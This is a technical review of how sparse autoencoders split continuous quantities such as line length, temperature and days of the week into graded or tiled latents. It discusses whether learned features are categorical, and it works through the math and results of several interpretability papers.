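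Capitalization can confound correlations with length, because capital letters often mark names, which may be longer or rarer than other words, or acronyms, which are short. In Claude's tokenizer, a capital can also take a separate token that has no width. Word class and word endings are confounds too. For example, a latent for nouns ending in "-ation" would fire only on long words. A latent that fires on a single token can also produce a misleading correlation. If "the" accounts for 5% of tokens, and token lengths have a mean of 4.5 and a standard deviation of 2.5, a latent that fires only on "the" will correlate at −0.14 with length. For words of several tokens, the number of tokens is a further confound.

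Artificial text could separate length from most of these. In another experiment, Sato and Sasano consistently replaced each token in the training text with a random string, which kept the grammar but broke the link between a word's letters and its meaning. One could also randomize the length of the strings, so that a common word might have twelve letters and a rare one two, then wrap the text at fixed widths and train a small model and an SAE on it. A latent that still tracked length in that model could not be tracking frequency, word class or meaning.

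## Why an autoencoder divides some quantities among many latents

An SAE put the toy transformer's attention difference into a single latent, while token position in GPT-2 and character count in Claude were each spread across many tuned latents. The difference is due partly to the shape of the path a vector follows as the quantity changes, and otherwise to the SAE's settings, mainly how many latents it has and how many can be active at once.

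### A circle and a ray

Suppose a vector moves around the unit circle as a quantity changes, with every angle equally common. Suppose also that an SAE has $n$ latents whose decoder directions are evenly spaced around the circle, and that only one can be active at a time, as in a TopK SAE with $k = 1$. Each latent then covers an arc of width $2\pi/n$, and every point is within an angle of $\pi/n$ of the nearest decoder direction.

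For a point at angle $\varphi$ from its latent's direction, the best activation is $\cos\varphi$, the length of the point's projection onto that direction. This leaves an error of length $\sin\varphi$. Averaging the squared error over the arc gives

$$\frac{n}{2\pi}\int_{-\pi/n}^{\pi/n} \sin^2\varphi \; d\varphi \;=\; \frac{1}{2} - \frac{\sin(2\pi/n)}{4\pi/n}$$

The error is 0.18 for 4 latents, 0.05 for 8 and 0.006 for 24. For large $n$ it is close to $\pi^2/3n^2$, so doubling the number of latents cuts the error to about a quarter.

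By contrast, when a quantity's representations lie on a ray, a single graded latent can reconstruct them exactly, so more latents wouldn't improve the reconstruction. The shape of the path therefore affects whether an SAE learns one graded latent or a bank of latents.

Sparsity matters too. If two latents can be active at once, four latents in two antipodal pairs rebuild every point on the circle exactly, and more latents cannot improve the reconstruction. They can still lower an L1 penalty. To rebuild a point between two neighbouring directions, the two activations must add up to more than 1 on average, because each direction points slightly the wrong way. The average sum is

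$$\frac{\tan(\pi/n)}{\pi/n}$$

which approaches 1 as the directions get closer together.

| Latents | Error, one active | Error, two active | Sum of activations, two active |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.18 | 0 | 1.27 |
| 8 | 0.05 | 0 | 1.05 |
| 24 | 0.006 | 0 | 1.01 |

The figures for two active latents assume the best possible activations. An ordinary SAE encoder can produce these exactly only for the four-latent version.

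In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) studied this ideal case, in which training chooses the activations directly, without an encoder. He proved that for a quantity on a single line, the best solution never needs more than two latents. One is enough if the quantity is at its minimum on more than half of the data. Otherwise, the solution is an antipodal pair, meaning two latents that point in opposite directions. Even a distant cluster of high values doesn't get its own latent.

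On a circle, adding another latent always reduces the loss, though soon by very little, so the ideal dictionary keeps dividing the circle among more latents. Dorrell derived a test for whether another latent can reduce the loss by comparing the largest leftover error with a limit set by the penalty. On a ray, one latent is enough to keep the error within the limit. On a circle, the error midway between two neighbouring latents exceeds the limit by 41% with 4 latents, 8% with 8 and 1% with 24.

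Whether an SAE divides a quantity among many latents generally depends on how many directions the data occupy when measured from the SAE's zero point (its decoder bias), and a straight line can occupy many. In the earlier example of a word's presence and amount, $x = p + s\,d$ with $p = (3, 0)$, $d = (0, 1)$ and $s$ between 0 and 4, the vectors point in directions from 0° to 53°. If $s$ is spread evenly, the activations of latents along $p$ and $d$ sum to 5 on average. That average falls to 4 with two latents that point to the ends of the line, and to 3.74 with an unlimited number of latents. An L1 penalty therefore favors dividing this line too, although a ReLU encoder cannot make a latent that peaks partway along it.

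### Common curves and rare features

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty on points from a circle and show solutions with 4, 8 and 24 latents. Several latents could fire at once, so the errors for one latent firing at a time do not apply here. Adding latents divided the circle into narrower arcs and slightly reduced the total loss. The loss levelled off only after the circle had taken up dozens of latents.

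Their concern is that a large SAE might keep refining a few common curves when it could be learning rare features. To study this, they treat training as a problem of sharing out latents, adapting a model that Ari Brill had built for neural networks in general. If feature $i$ is present on a fraction $p_i$ of inputs and has $n_i$ latents, the SAE minimises

$$\sum_i p_i\, L_i(n_i) \quad \text{with} \quad \sum_i n_i = N$$

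where $L_i$ is the loss on inputs that contain the feature and $N$ is the size of the dictionary. This assumes that each latent serves only one feature and that different features occupy perpendicular directions. Neither is quite true, as Michaud and colleagues acknowledge.

For a feature that is either present or absent, the first latent removes most of the loss and further ones do nothing. If all features were like this, the best dictionary of $N$ latents would have one for each of the $N$ most common features. For a feature that lies on a manifold, the loss may fall gradually with the number of latents $n$, as $n^{-\beta}$, where a small $\beta$ means that it keeps falling slowly as many latents are added. The other important number, $\alpha$, describes how quickly features become rare. When features are sorted from most to least common, the frequency $p_i$ of the $i$-th feature is proportional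 to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$.

If every feature is a manifold with the same $\beta$, the outcome depends on which number is larger. When $\beta > \alpha$, the number of features that the SAE discovers grows in proportion to $N$. When $\beta < \alpha$, it grows only as

$$N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, the exponent is 0.7, so doubling the dictionary yields about 62% more features. Most of the new latents go to manifolds that the SAE has already found.

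Even one manifold can greatly limit how many features an SAE discovers. Michaud and colleagues simulated a case in which the most common feature was a manifold and all the others were either present or absent, with $\alpha = 0.5$. When $\beta$ was much smaller than $\alpha$, an SAE with 100 million latents discovered only 3 million features.

It is easy to check this figure. The manifold should keep gaining latents until the next one would help no more than learning a new feature. If the SAE has found $D$ features and the manifold has $n$ latents, the balance is at

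$$\beta\, p_1\, n^{-(1+\beta)} = p_D = p_1 D^{-1.5}$$

With 100 million latents and $\beta = 0.05$, the solution assigns 97 million latents to the manifold and 2.9 million to everything else. With $\beta = 1$, it assigns about 1 million to the manifold, and the SAE finds 99 million features.

### Do real dictionaries fill up with tiles?

Michaud and colleagues leave this question open, because nobody knows $\alpha$ or $\beta$ for a real model. They estimated $\beta$ by training SAEs on spheres of different dimensions. With 6 to 8 dimensions, $\beta$ was about 0.05, and the loss was still falling at 10,000 latents. However, every point on these spheres was the same distance from the centre.

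When they let the distance vary between 0.5 and 2, the loss stopped improving at about two latents per dimension, which suggests one pair of opposite latents for each axis. They consider this the strongest argument that manifolds do not take up most of the latents in real dictionaries, because variation in length seems realistic. Such variation also fits Chris Olah's definition in the Anthropic update, under which scaling a point on a manifold changes the feature's intensity.

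A likely reason for the plateau is that a latent with a negative bias fires over a range of angles that depends on the vector's length. For example, a latent with a unit-length encoder direction and a bias of −0.87 fires within 30° of its direction on vectors of length 1, within 64° on vectors of length 2, and never on vectors of length 0.5. A latent without a bias fires over the same range of angles at every length, but that range is half the circle, and four such latents are enough for an exact reconstruction.

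If this is right, the plateau comes from the encoder, not the shape of the data. A circle whose vectors vary in length has as many directions as one whose vectors all have the same length, so Dorrell's ideal dictionary would keep dividing it. A TopK encoder might too, because it compares latents with each other, and without biases, doubling a vector's length doubles all of their scores and leaves the order unchanged. The plateau appeared with ReLU and JumpReLU encoders, so it is weaker evidence about TopK.

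The estimates of $\alpha$ are less convincing. Michaud and colleagues sorted the latents of two SAEs from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection for the Gemma 2 models, by how often they fire. On logarithmic scales, the frequencies fell with a slope of −0.74 for the SAE with 16,000 latents and −0.57 for the one with 32,000. They inferred an $\alpha$ of roughly 0.5 to 0.7. But by their own definition the slope should be $-(1+\alpha)$, which would make $\alpha$ negative, between −0.43 and −0.26. Frequencies that fall so slowly would favour learning new features over dividing old ones, whatever $\beta$ is. Neither reading is reliable, because the slope describes only some of the latents and a latent's frequency may differ from a feature's.

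A more direct approach is to look for nearly parallel latents, because neighbours on a finely divided curve should be nearly parallel. Michaud and colleagues found few in layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Some SAEs had between 10 and 100 latents with a cosine similarity above 0.97 to their nearest neighbour. In the one SAE where the researchers examined these latents, each one's neighbour was dead, meaning that it did not fire once in more than 250 million tokens. Many of the live latents responded to single digits or letters, and the researchers wonder whether the SAE had begun to tile a manifold before half of the latents involved died. In Inception-v1, an image model, a meaningful share of latents did have nearly parallel neighbours, but these could be duplicates, which an L1 penalty does little to discourage.

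This check can detect only very fine division. On a circle, neighbouring latents have a cosine above 0.97 only if there are at least 26 of them. Latents are further apart in higher dimensions, where even 10,000 random directions in eight dimensions have nearest neighbours with a cosine of about 0.94. The Gemma result is therefore good evidence against heavy tiling of a simple curve, but little evidence for or against a bank of ten latents.

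### Capture, shattering and dilution

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, look at individual quantities and ask whether an SAE keeps each one together. By their definition, an SAE captures a manifold if a small, fixed group of latents $S$ can rebuild all of it:

$$\Big\lVert x - \sum_{i \in S} f_i(x)\, d_i \Big\rVert \leq \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } x \text{ on the manifold}$$

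The latents in a group serve as coordinates for a manifold when there are no more of them than there are dimensions in the smallest flat space containing it, which has two dimensions for a circle and three for a helix. Their activations then change smoothly along the curve.

The alternative is tiling, in which each latent covers a region of the manifold. Bhalla and colleagues distinguish two versions. In *shattering*, different regions activate almost entirely different latents. In *dilution*, the sets of active latents overlap a lot, but no compact group can reconstruct the whole manifold.

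A real SAE could represent a circle about as compactly as possible and still fail the definition of capture, because its activations cannot be negative. Two latents can therefore rebuild only the points in the wedge between their directions, and a full circle around the zero point needs at least three latents, or four if they form antipodal pairs. Bhalla and colleagues prove that capture occurs under certain conditions, but their proof uses an idealised encoder that can give latents negative values.

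They tested the idea on synthetic data with 48 manifolds, including circles, spheres, helices and line segments, in a 128-dimensional space. Each vector was the sum of points from four manifolds. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents and allowed between 3 and 25 to be active per vector. The SAEs captured the manifolds best with around 4 active latents, and did worse with fewer or more. Latents responded to several unrelated manifolds when too few could be active, while allowing many more made redundant latents fire on each point and become less specific.

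Even the best setting must have missed some of the variance. It had four active latents for four manifolds, an average of one each, and by the circle formula, two latents that are active one at a time explain only half of a circle's variance. The experiment still shows that changing only the number of active latents changes how an SAE organises the same data.

Bhalla and colleagues took real activations from layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B. They trained five types of SAE, with 32,768 or 65,536 latents, on 500 million tokens, and analysed the SAEs that explained more than 85% of the variance. The quantities included temperature, age, the year, the time and day of the week, and sentence length. For temperature, they ran 150 prompts that each stated the outdoor temperature in Fahrenheit.

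To confirm that the model uses these manifolds, they moved activations in small steps between the averages for neighbouring values. The model's predictions changed smoothly, for instance along the range of words from "freezing" to "burning". As with the character count in Claude, this is evidence about the manifolds, not about any latent's activation.

None of the SAEs achieved compact capture. As Bhalla and colleagues added latents to the group, the variance explained levelled off only after the group had many more latents than the manifold had dimensions. They conclude that current SAEs preserve these manifolds in a diluted form, spread over many partly redundant latents.

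The method for choosing the groups may exaggerate this. It added one latent at a time, picking the decoder direction that explained the most remaining variance and then removing everything along that direction. Once it picks one latent of an antipodal pair, the other has no variance left to explain, so it comes last. Two antipodal pairs reconstruct a circle perfectly, but the first two latents picked would explain only half of its variance. Adding both latents of an antipodal pair together would be fairer.

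The result is also an average over all manifolds, so it hides any differences between manifolds of different shapes, which matter most here. Bhalla and colleagues classify temperature, age and sentence length as lines, the days of the week as a circle and years as a helix. If whether a quantity gets graded latents or a bank of latents depends on its shape, the lines should need fewer latents than the helix.

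*Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a post by the same team at the interpretability company Goodfire, describes two latents for temperature. One, labelled as cold weather, fires at the low end, and the other, labelled as extreme heat, fires at the high end. Both labels are accurate, but neither shows that the latent covers part of a scale. The two latents might be an antipodal pair or the ends of a longer bank, and their tuning curves and decoder directions would show which.

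For calendar years, most SAEs had some latents that indicate the decade and others that fire once every ten years. The periodic latents may result from tokenization. Llama 3's tokenizer splits numbers into groups of at most three digits, so "1987" becomes "198" and "7", and the researchers took activations from the last token. A latent that fires on 1977, 1987 and 1997 may just be a latent for the token "7".

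Since no single latent reveals a diluted manifold, Bhalla and colleagues looked for a way to find its latents as a group. They binarised the activations, with $s_i = 1$ for an active latent and −1 for an inactive one, and fitted an Ising model, which physicists use to describe interacting magnets:

$$p(s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\, s_i s_j + \sum_i h_i s_i\Big)$$

Here $h_i$ accounts for how often latent $i$ fires, and $J_{ij}$ measures how strongly latents $i$ and $j$ tend to fire together or separately, controlling for the other latents. Couplings should be positive between latents that jointly span a manifold and negative between latents that divide it into separate regions.

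On nine latents, three each for colours, days and temperature, the couplings separated the groups clearly but the similarity of decoder directions did not. Searching for near-parallel latents can therefore miss banks as well as heavy tiling. Applied to a full SAE, the method recovered temperature, colours and political bias, along with a manifold for imprecision in scientific measurements that the researchers had not been looking for. Bhalla and colleagues still call the method a workaround, because latents that respond to several things blur the groups. Because it uses binarised activations, it can find the members of a bank but would probably overlook a quantity carried by a single graded latent.

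### A model of the hippocampus

*Discretization of continuous input spaces in the hippocampal autoencoder* includes a comparison that helps show how much of the tiling comes from the autoencoder and how much from the data. The paper is about the hippocampus, the brain region that contains place cells and is involved in memory and navigation. Amil, Freire and Verschure trained autoencoders with 1,000 hidden units on images from virtual arenas. Some autoencoders only had to reconstruct the images, while others also had a sparsity penalty.

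Without the penalty, many units fired almost everywhere in the arena, while with it, most fired in only one or two places, like place cells. A linear decoder could recover the location about equally well from both kinds of autoencoder, so the penalty changed how the units divided up the information about location without changing how much there was.

With sound, too, units in the sparse autoencoders each responded to a narrow band of frequencies, and together they covered the range evenly. When the researchers trained on more samples near 45 Hz, the units clustered around that frequency. The number of units in a region thus depended on how many training samples fell in it. A similar effect might partly explain why Claude's character-count latents each cover a wider range at high counts, since long lines are rarer than short ones.

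The comparison with language-model SAEs is not exact. The penalty in this study is

$$\frac{\lambda}{mn}\,\big\lVert I - Z^{\top}Z \big\rVert$$

where $Z$ holds the activations of $n$ units on a batch of $m$ inputs. It pushes units to be uncorrelated and about equally active, which encourages tiling more directly than an L1 penalty does. The encoders are also convolutional networks with several layers, so they can produce a tuned unit even for a quantity that lies on a straight line. The sound experiment is the clearer of the two, because frequency is a known quantity, whereas the two-dimensional image space came from an algorithm that can make continuous data look clustered.

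### What the number of latents measures

An SAE may use ten latents for a quantity that the model does not divide into ten parts. A circle, for example, has no parts, but an SAE may give it 4, 8 or 24 latents depending on the dictionary and the sparsity rule. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) makes the general point that researchers choose a dictionary's width, whereas the number of features in the model is unknown.

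Olah reached a similar conclusion from geometry. Each point on a feature manifold defines a ray, and one could treat each ray as a feature, but no ray is privileged over the others. There would be infinitely many such features, so a dictionary of any size can include only a sample of them.

*ELROND* (2026) measured how dictionary size affects the number of latents used, though for a visual concept rather than a quantity. It trained SAEs on 50,000 gradients from an image generator, all for the concept "monster", and always allowed 32 active latents per input. With a dictionary of 2,048 latents, 1,497 were active on at least one input. With 65,536, the number rose to 9,228. The data were the same each time, so the increase reflects the dictionary alone. The number of active latents grew about sixfold while the dictionary grew 32-fold, which suggests that the extra latents became less and less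 useful.

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) reports that larger SAEs add some latents for information that smaller ones missed, and others that encode much the same information as before. So when a wider SAE has more latents for a quantity, they may improve the estimate of that quantity or only divide the same information among more latents. Comparing how well each SAE's latents predict the quantity on new text would show which.

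Comparisons between SAEs should also focus on whole banks of latents. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) distinguishes "latent" from "feature" because two dictionaries can allocate the same information differently. Bhalla and colleagues found only weak agreement between their SAEs when they compared decoder directions or activations on random text, but strong agreement when they restricted the comparison to inputs from one manifold.

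An autoencoder may divide a quantity into a similar number of latents at different dictionary sizes even if the model itself has no such divisions. Crosscoders of three sizes divided Claude's character count into similar ranges, but the benefit of extra latents on a curve shrinks quickly. If all three dictionaries had many rarer features left to learn, each could have stopped adding latents to the curve at about the same point. Retraining at one size with a much weaker or stronger sparsity penalty would be a better test, because boundaries that come from the model should not move.

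## Whether learned features are categories

An SAE can divide a smooth curve into latents with accurate labels such as "around 20 characters", so accurate labels do not show that the language model works with separate categories. The claim that features are categorical is also ambiguous, because it can be about what the model stores, what each latent represents, or what an analyst can safely ignore. Evidence against one of these claims often does not count against the others.

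### Three claims and what would refute them

The *storage claim* is that the model represents only discrete concepts, so any apparent scale is a series of separate entries. Refuting it requires a value between two stored ones that the model treats as lying between them. Character count is a poor test because counts are whole numbers, and a defender of the claim could treat 150 counts as 150 separate categories. Temperature is a better test because it is continuous, and Llama's predictions did change smoothly when Bhalla and colleagues moved its activations between neighbouring temperatures. But halfway between two close temperatures, a blend of their answers looks much like an intermediate answer. A stricter test would fit the curve without the averages for, for example, 60 to 80 degrees, and check whether points on that part of the curve still produce words for mild weather.

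The storage claim may also be true of only some features. The discrete states that Miao and colleagues found in a model of 3D objects fit the claim well.

The *labelling claim* is that each latent represents one concept. A latent that encodes a quantity is consistent with this, because a quantity such as "distance from the last full stop" is one concept. A latent refutes the claim if it activates strongly on one thing and weakly on unrelated things, like the latent that fires strongly in Python docstrings and weakly on miscellaneous text. A concept that no latent or small group of latents represents would also count against the claim.

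The *measurement claim* is that an analysis loses little by recording only which latents are active. It fails if binarising the activations makes something important worse, such as the model's predictions, a probe for the quantity or the effect of steering. The claim probably fails for the toy transformer's order latent, even though a single label describes that latent well. It holds better for a bank of narrowly tuned latents, because knowing which ones are active preserves much of the quantity, even though the model stores it as a curve.

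### Rays, circles and cones

Chris Olah's definition of linearity treats a feature as a ray, with distance along the ray representing the feature's intensity. Under this definition, a latent whose activation varies by degree is an ordinary linear feature. It looks like an exception only because people usually label latents by concept.

A single ray is not always enough. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, define a feature as a function that maps some set of inputs to points in one or more dimensions. It is *reducible* if one can rotate and shift these points so that their coordinates split into two groups, $a$ and $b$, that satisfy either of two conditions:

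$$p(a,b) = p(a)\,p(b) \qquad \text{or} \qquad p(a,b) = w\,p_1(a)\,\delta(b) + (1-w)\,p_2(a,b)$$

The left-hand condition means that the two groups are independent. Latitude and longitude might be independent, and could then be treated as two separate features. The right-hand condition describes a mixture, in which $b$ is exactly zero for a share $w$ of the inputs. Dog breeds would be a mixture if each breed had its own direction. A feature that satisfies neither condition under any rotation is *irreducible*. Points spread evenly around a circle form an irreducible feature. Their coordinates are not independent, because knowing the horizontal one leaves at most two possible values for the vertical one, and they are not a mixture, because no straight line contains more than two of them.

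To find such features, Engels and colleagues grouped SAE latents with similar decoder directions, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and examined the result with PCA. They found circles for the days of the week and the months in both GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, and for the years of the 20th century in GPT-2. The circles usually appeared in the second and third principal components, while the first component tracked intensity and set the circle's radius, so the shape resembles a cone. This fits Olah's account closely, since distance from the tip gives the strength and the angle gives the day. Engels and colleagues agree that their features are linear in the sense of lying in a small flat subspace, and dispute only that the subspace must have one dimension.

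A circle of days does not by itself refute the storage claim, because there are only seven days. Taken literally, the mixture condition would make seven exact points reducible, since a line through two of them holds two sevenths of the data. Engels and colleagues therefore use softer scores. One, the mixture index, is the largest share of points that fits inside a narrow band around a line. It would be about 0.22 for an evenly filled circle and 0.29 for seven equally common points on one. GPT-2's days scored 0.475. Variation in intensity may explain some of the gap, because it moves points towards the centre. The days, months and years stand out as irreducible compared with GPT-2's other groups of latents, but the score doesn't show that the days form a continuous circle.

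The causal evidence is stronger. Engels and colleagues intervened on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B and found that the models use the circles for modular addition, such as working out which day is two days after Monday. They also report that the circles represent time as continuous. If so, points between Monday and Tuesday have a meaning, contrary to the storage claim.

### One curve, two descriptions

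In their study of line breaks in Claude, Gurnee and colleagues take a third position, treating the ten tuned latents and the curve of character counts as two descriptions of the same object. An analyst can explain the model's behaviour with either, but the latents split one curve into many interacting pieces, which the researchers call a "complexity tax".

One can estimate this tax in bits. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, treat an SAE as a code for sending activation vectors to someone who already has the decoder. If $L_0$ of $D$ latents are active and each activation takes $B$ bits, the message length is at most about

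$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 D)$$

Describing one token's activations in a public GPT-2 SAE takes 1,405 bits, given 65 active latents out of 25,000 and 7 bits per activation. The sizes of the activations account for 455 of these bits, or about a third. The other 950 list the active latents in a particular order. The order carries no information, and leaving it out reduces the 950 bits to about 650, which raises the share for sizes to 41%. Both shares depend on the 7 bits per activation, which is an assumption and not a measurement of the precision GPT-2 needs.

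In the same SAE, describing one active graded latent takes 21.6 bits, and describing two active neighbours from a bank takes 43.2. If the sender and receiver share the order of the bank, the sender can name one latent and use one extra bit to indicate which neighbour is also active, which reduces the total to 29.6 bits. Almost a third of the bits used to describe this point on the curve therefore come from ignoring that the latents belong together.

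A discrete code that reconstructs activations well is not evidence of categories, because a large enough code can reconstruct anything. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent could reconstruct perfectly and have no interesting structure. Ayonrinde and colleagues calculate that a similar extreme, giving GPT-2 a separate latent for every possible text of 128 tokens, would take 13,993 bits per token. They multiply the 7 bits for the activation's size by the bits that identify the latent, but their own formula adds them. Adding them gives about 2,006 bits, so the ordinary SAE still uses fewer bits, but the difference is much smaller than they state.

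### What on-or-off activations lose

Reconstruction error is a poor guide to whether binarising a latent preserves the quantity it encodes. In the earlier example, a latent is 0 when a word is absent and ranges from 3 to 7 when it is present, depending on an amount. If the amounts are evenly spread, replacing every nonzero activation with the average, 5, loses only 5% of the latent's squared contribution but removes all information about the amount.

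The number of levels matters too. If a quantity is evenly spread and one records only which of $L$ equal bins it falls into, the bins explain

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{1}{L^2}$$

of its variance. Two levels give 0.75, four give 0.94 and 16 give 0.996. A few bits therefore capture most of a scale, although 16 levels for 150 character counts would each be about 9 characters wide, too coarse to decide whether a short word fits.

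In *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, Cho, Yang and colleagues (2025) used Llama 3.2 to train autoencoders whose activations are all 0 or 1. They report no significant difference in reconstruction from ordinary SAEs, but the binary version's loss was 1.25 to 2 times that of a TopK SAE in each of the five layers they tested.

Cho and colleagues then let several binary units jointly set the size of each latent's contribution, while keeping the number of decoder directions the same. In layer 11 of the 1B model, the loss was 0.0110 with one bit per latent, 0.0077 with two, 0.0070 with three and 0.0066 with four. Two bits were enough to match the TopK SAE, whose loss was 0.008. The number of active latents fell from 5,464 with one bit to 2,841 with four. They suggest that a binary autoencoder splits continuous attributes among several latents, and that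 the extra bits merge these latents again.

*SPARLING* (2023) reports a similar result for a network that is not an SAE but has an extremely sparse middle layer. Sorting the nonzero activations into 16 levels changed accuracy by no more than 0.1%. The exact sizes of the activations also mattered less as the layer became sparser. Both results suggest that activations need only a few levels for many purposes, but more than just on and off.

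Cho and colleagues also tried compressing activations with binary codes. The rebuilt vectors had cosine similarities of 0.68 to 0.86 with the originals. Cho and colleagues attribute these low values to a loss of radial information, but cosine similarity ignores vector length, so the codes must have distorted the vectors' directions.

Probing results give more support to the categorical reading. Quirke and colleagues' binary skip-transcoders did better than continuous ones in most layers on a benchmark for classifying texts from a few latents. The table gives average scores over three training runs on SmolLM2-135M. The fine-tuned versions had extra training to preserve the language model's predictions.

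| Layer | Continuous | Binary | Continuous, fine-tuned | Binary, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.4 | 64.5 | 69.1 | 64.0 |
| 9 | 60.3 | 66.9 | 60.4 | 67.8 |
| 18 | 64.7 | 68.2 | 66.4 | 68.9 |
| 27 | 74.7 | 76.4 | 74.5 | 77.3 |

According to the paper's text, the binary version was worse before fine-tuning, but in the table it is ahead in three of four layers both before and after. The table's results support the measurement claim, though the benchmark is limited to testing for concepts. A coder trained to be binary can also move information from activation sizes into its choice of active latents, so the scores do not measure what binarising an *existing* SAE would lose.

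Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, binarised the latent activations of existing SAEs from Gemma Scope. They summed each latent's activations over a whole text, recorded 1 if the total exceeded 1 and 0 otherwise, and trained a logistic regression on the results. For detecting toxic text in several languages, the binary features reached F1 scores of 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.80 to 0.85 for the model's hidden states. In their other classification tasks, binarising all the latents performed about as well as keeping the activation sizes of the 20 or 50 strongest latents on each token, a method that takes more computation.

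On-or-off features can work very well for sorting texts into two classes. But the comparison with hidden states is uneven, because the hidden-state probe used only the last token while the SAE features covered the whole text. Activation size also still matters before the cut-off. A latent that fires at 0.4 gets a 1 if it fires on three tokens but a 0 if it fires on only two. Toxicity labels are yes-or-no, so these tasks don't test whether the features preserve a scale. Using the same binary features to predict, at each token, the number of characters since the last line break would be a fairer test of the measurement claim for quantities.

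The evidence from steering is weaker. Cho and colleagues compared 512 prompts containing eight worked examples with 512 containing none, averaged the latents' activations in each set, and built a steering vector from the largest differences. In a sentiment task on film reviews, the binary autoencoder's vector improved the model's accuracy without examples more than the vectors from ordinary SAEs did. But averaging an on-or-off activation over 512 prompts gives a frequency, such as 0.3, and the vector adds each latent in proportion to the difference in frequency, so the steering was graded even though the activations were binary.

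A latent can also be binary without marking a clean category. Quirke and colleagues describe one with a perfect automatic interpretability score and a label about the verb "search". It fires on "searching", "looking" and "quest", but not on several other occurrences of these words in the same texts. The random texts in the scoring test seldom include such near misses. Quirke and colleagues suspect that no method can fully remove mixed meanings from a dictionary, and that the mind may not consist of "logical atoms". Their experiments on two small language models cannot settle that question.

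### Describing a word by its set of active latents

*Beyond a Bag of Features* tests the measurement claim on human concepts. It represents each word by the set of latents that fire on it, and measures the similarity of two words by the overlap of their sets:

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{|S(w) \cap S(w')|}{|S(w) \cup S(w')|}$$

The researchers asked whether this similarity groups words into the categories people use, such as birds, and whether it predicts how typical people consider each member. For example, people consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin.

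On the small language model Gemma 3 270M, sets of active latents recovered the category boundaries no more reliably than the model's own vectors did. Similarities between these sets barely correlated with human judgements of typicality. Typicality is a matter of degree, but the loss of activation sizes may not fully explain this result, because cosine similarity between the full vectors keeps all the magnitudes and earlier work found that it also fails to capture typicality. The model may lack the information, or both measures may fail to extract it. Repeating the test with an overlap that weights each latent by its activation would show how much treating latents as simply on or off contributes.

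Another experiment adds up to five adjectives to each of 200 nouns. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so the latents that fire on "shovel" should keep firing in "yellow shovel", with others added for the colour. The study found that the way the set of active latents changed differed substantially from the changes in meaning that people perceive.

The study separates lost latents whose input to the activation function was close to zero from those with strongly negative inputs. This matters for quantities because a latent can disappear from the set when the underlying projection has barely changed, for example if its threshold is 0.5 and its input drops from 0.55 to 0.45. Strongly negative inputs would be better evidence that the adjective suppressed the concept. In TopK SAEs, a latent can also be lost because other latents have larger inputs.

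### Autoencoders for whole curves

Another response to the complexity tax is to build autoencoders whose latents can each cover a whole curve. Dooms and Gauderis (2025), in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, use latents that multiply two readings of the activation vector:

$$f_j(x) = (l_j \cdot x)(r_j \cdot x)$$

The autoencoder reconstructs the table of all products of two entries of $x$, written $xx^{\top}$, instead of $x$. For a vector with 1,000 entries, the table has a million entries, but the training procedure can compute the reconstruction error from inner products without writing the table out. The decoder reuses the encoder's weights, and a penalty encourages each latent to fire strongly on a few inputs without shrinking all its activations.

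Sums of such latents can respond to curves. Suppose a quantity moves $x$ around a circle of radius $r$ in the plane of two perpendicular unit directions, $w_1$ and $w_2$. Then

$$(w_1 \cdot x)^2 + (w_2 \cdot x)^2 = r^2$$

at every point, so one latent of this form fires equally all the way around. Its activation indicates that the feature is present and how intense it is, but not where $x$ is on the circle. To find the position, one projects $x$ onto $w_1$ and $w_2$. A label that only names the concept then suits the activation, while the quantity is in the coordinates. The same applies on a straight line, where a latent that outputs $s^2$ replaces an antipodal pair and the projection is needed to recover the sign.

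The examples from the 2025 paper include an off-centre circle for the first digits of a year and a triangle for different senses of "new". *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues, 2026) compares three versions of the bilinear autoencoder on the 0.8-billion-parameter model Qwen 3.5. In the *atomic* version, each latent is a single squared projection. A *composite* latent is a weighted sum of a few squared projections, and a *quadratic* latent can combine any number. In every layer tested, reconstruction was worst with atomic latents and best with quadratic ones. This order follows partly from the design, because each version gives the latents more freedom than the one before.

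In layer 18, five dimensions captured most composite latents well. Many were close to one-dimensional, with a long tail of more complex shapes. Quadratic latents, which training did not push to be simple, spread over many dimensions.

A latent with several dimensions can represent categories instead of a continuum. Dooms and colleagues show one for the United States that contains separate clusters for the tokens in "U.S." Another latent varies gradually, with uses of "drug" lying between common addictions such as coffee, smoking and alcohol. The researchers chose these examples by hand and leave causal tests to future work. Running the method on text with known character counts would be a good check, because the shape of the curve that represents those counts is already known.

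Bilinear latents are not canonical units either. When Dooms and colleagues varied the sparsity penalty, individual latents were only 15% to 50% similar between autoencoders, although the overall space they covered agreed by more than 90% when the penalties were similar. So which curves are treated as single features still depends partly on training.

### Labels, steering and circuit graphs

If a latent carries a quantity, its label should name the quantity and the direction of the scale, as in "higher further from the last full stop". The label of a tuned latent should give its range and the bank it belongs to. Ayonrinde and colleagues argue that an explanation is interpretable only if the explanation of several latents together is the sum of their separate explanations. Banks of tuned latents do not meet this condition. In the earlier example, the latents for "around 10" and "around 20"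 together indicate 14, but listing their labels does not give that value. The bank as a whole would meet the condition if it had its own label, with a rule for reading off the value.

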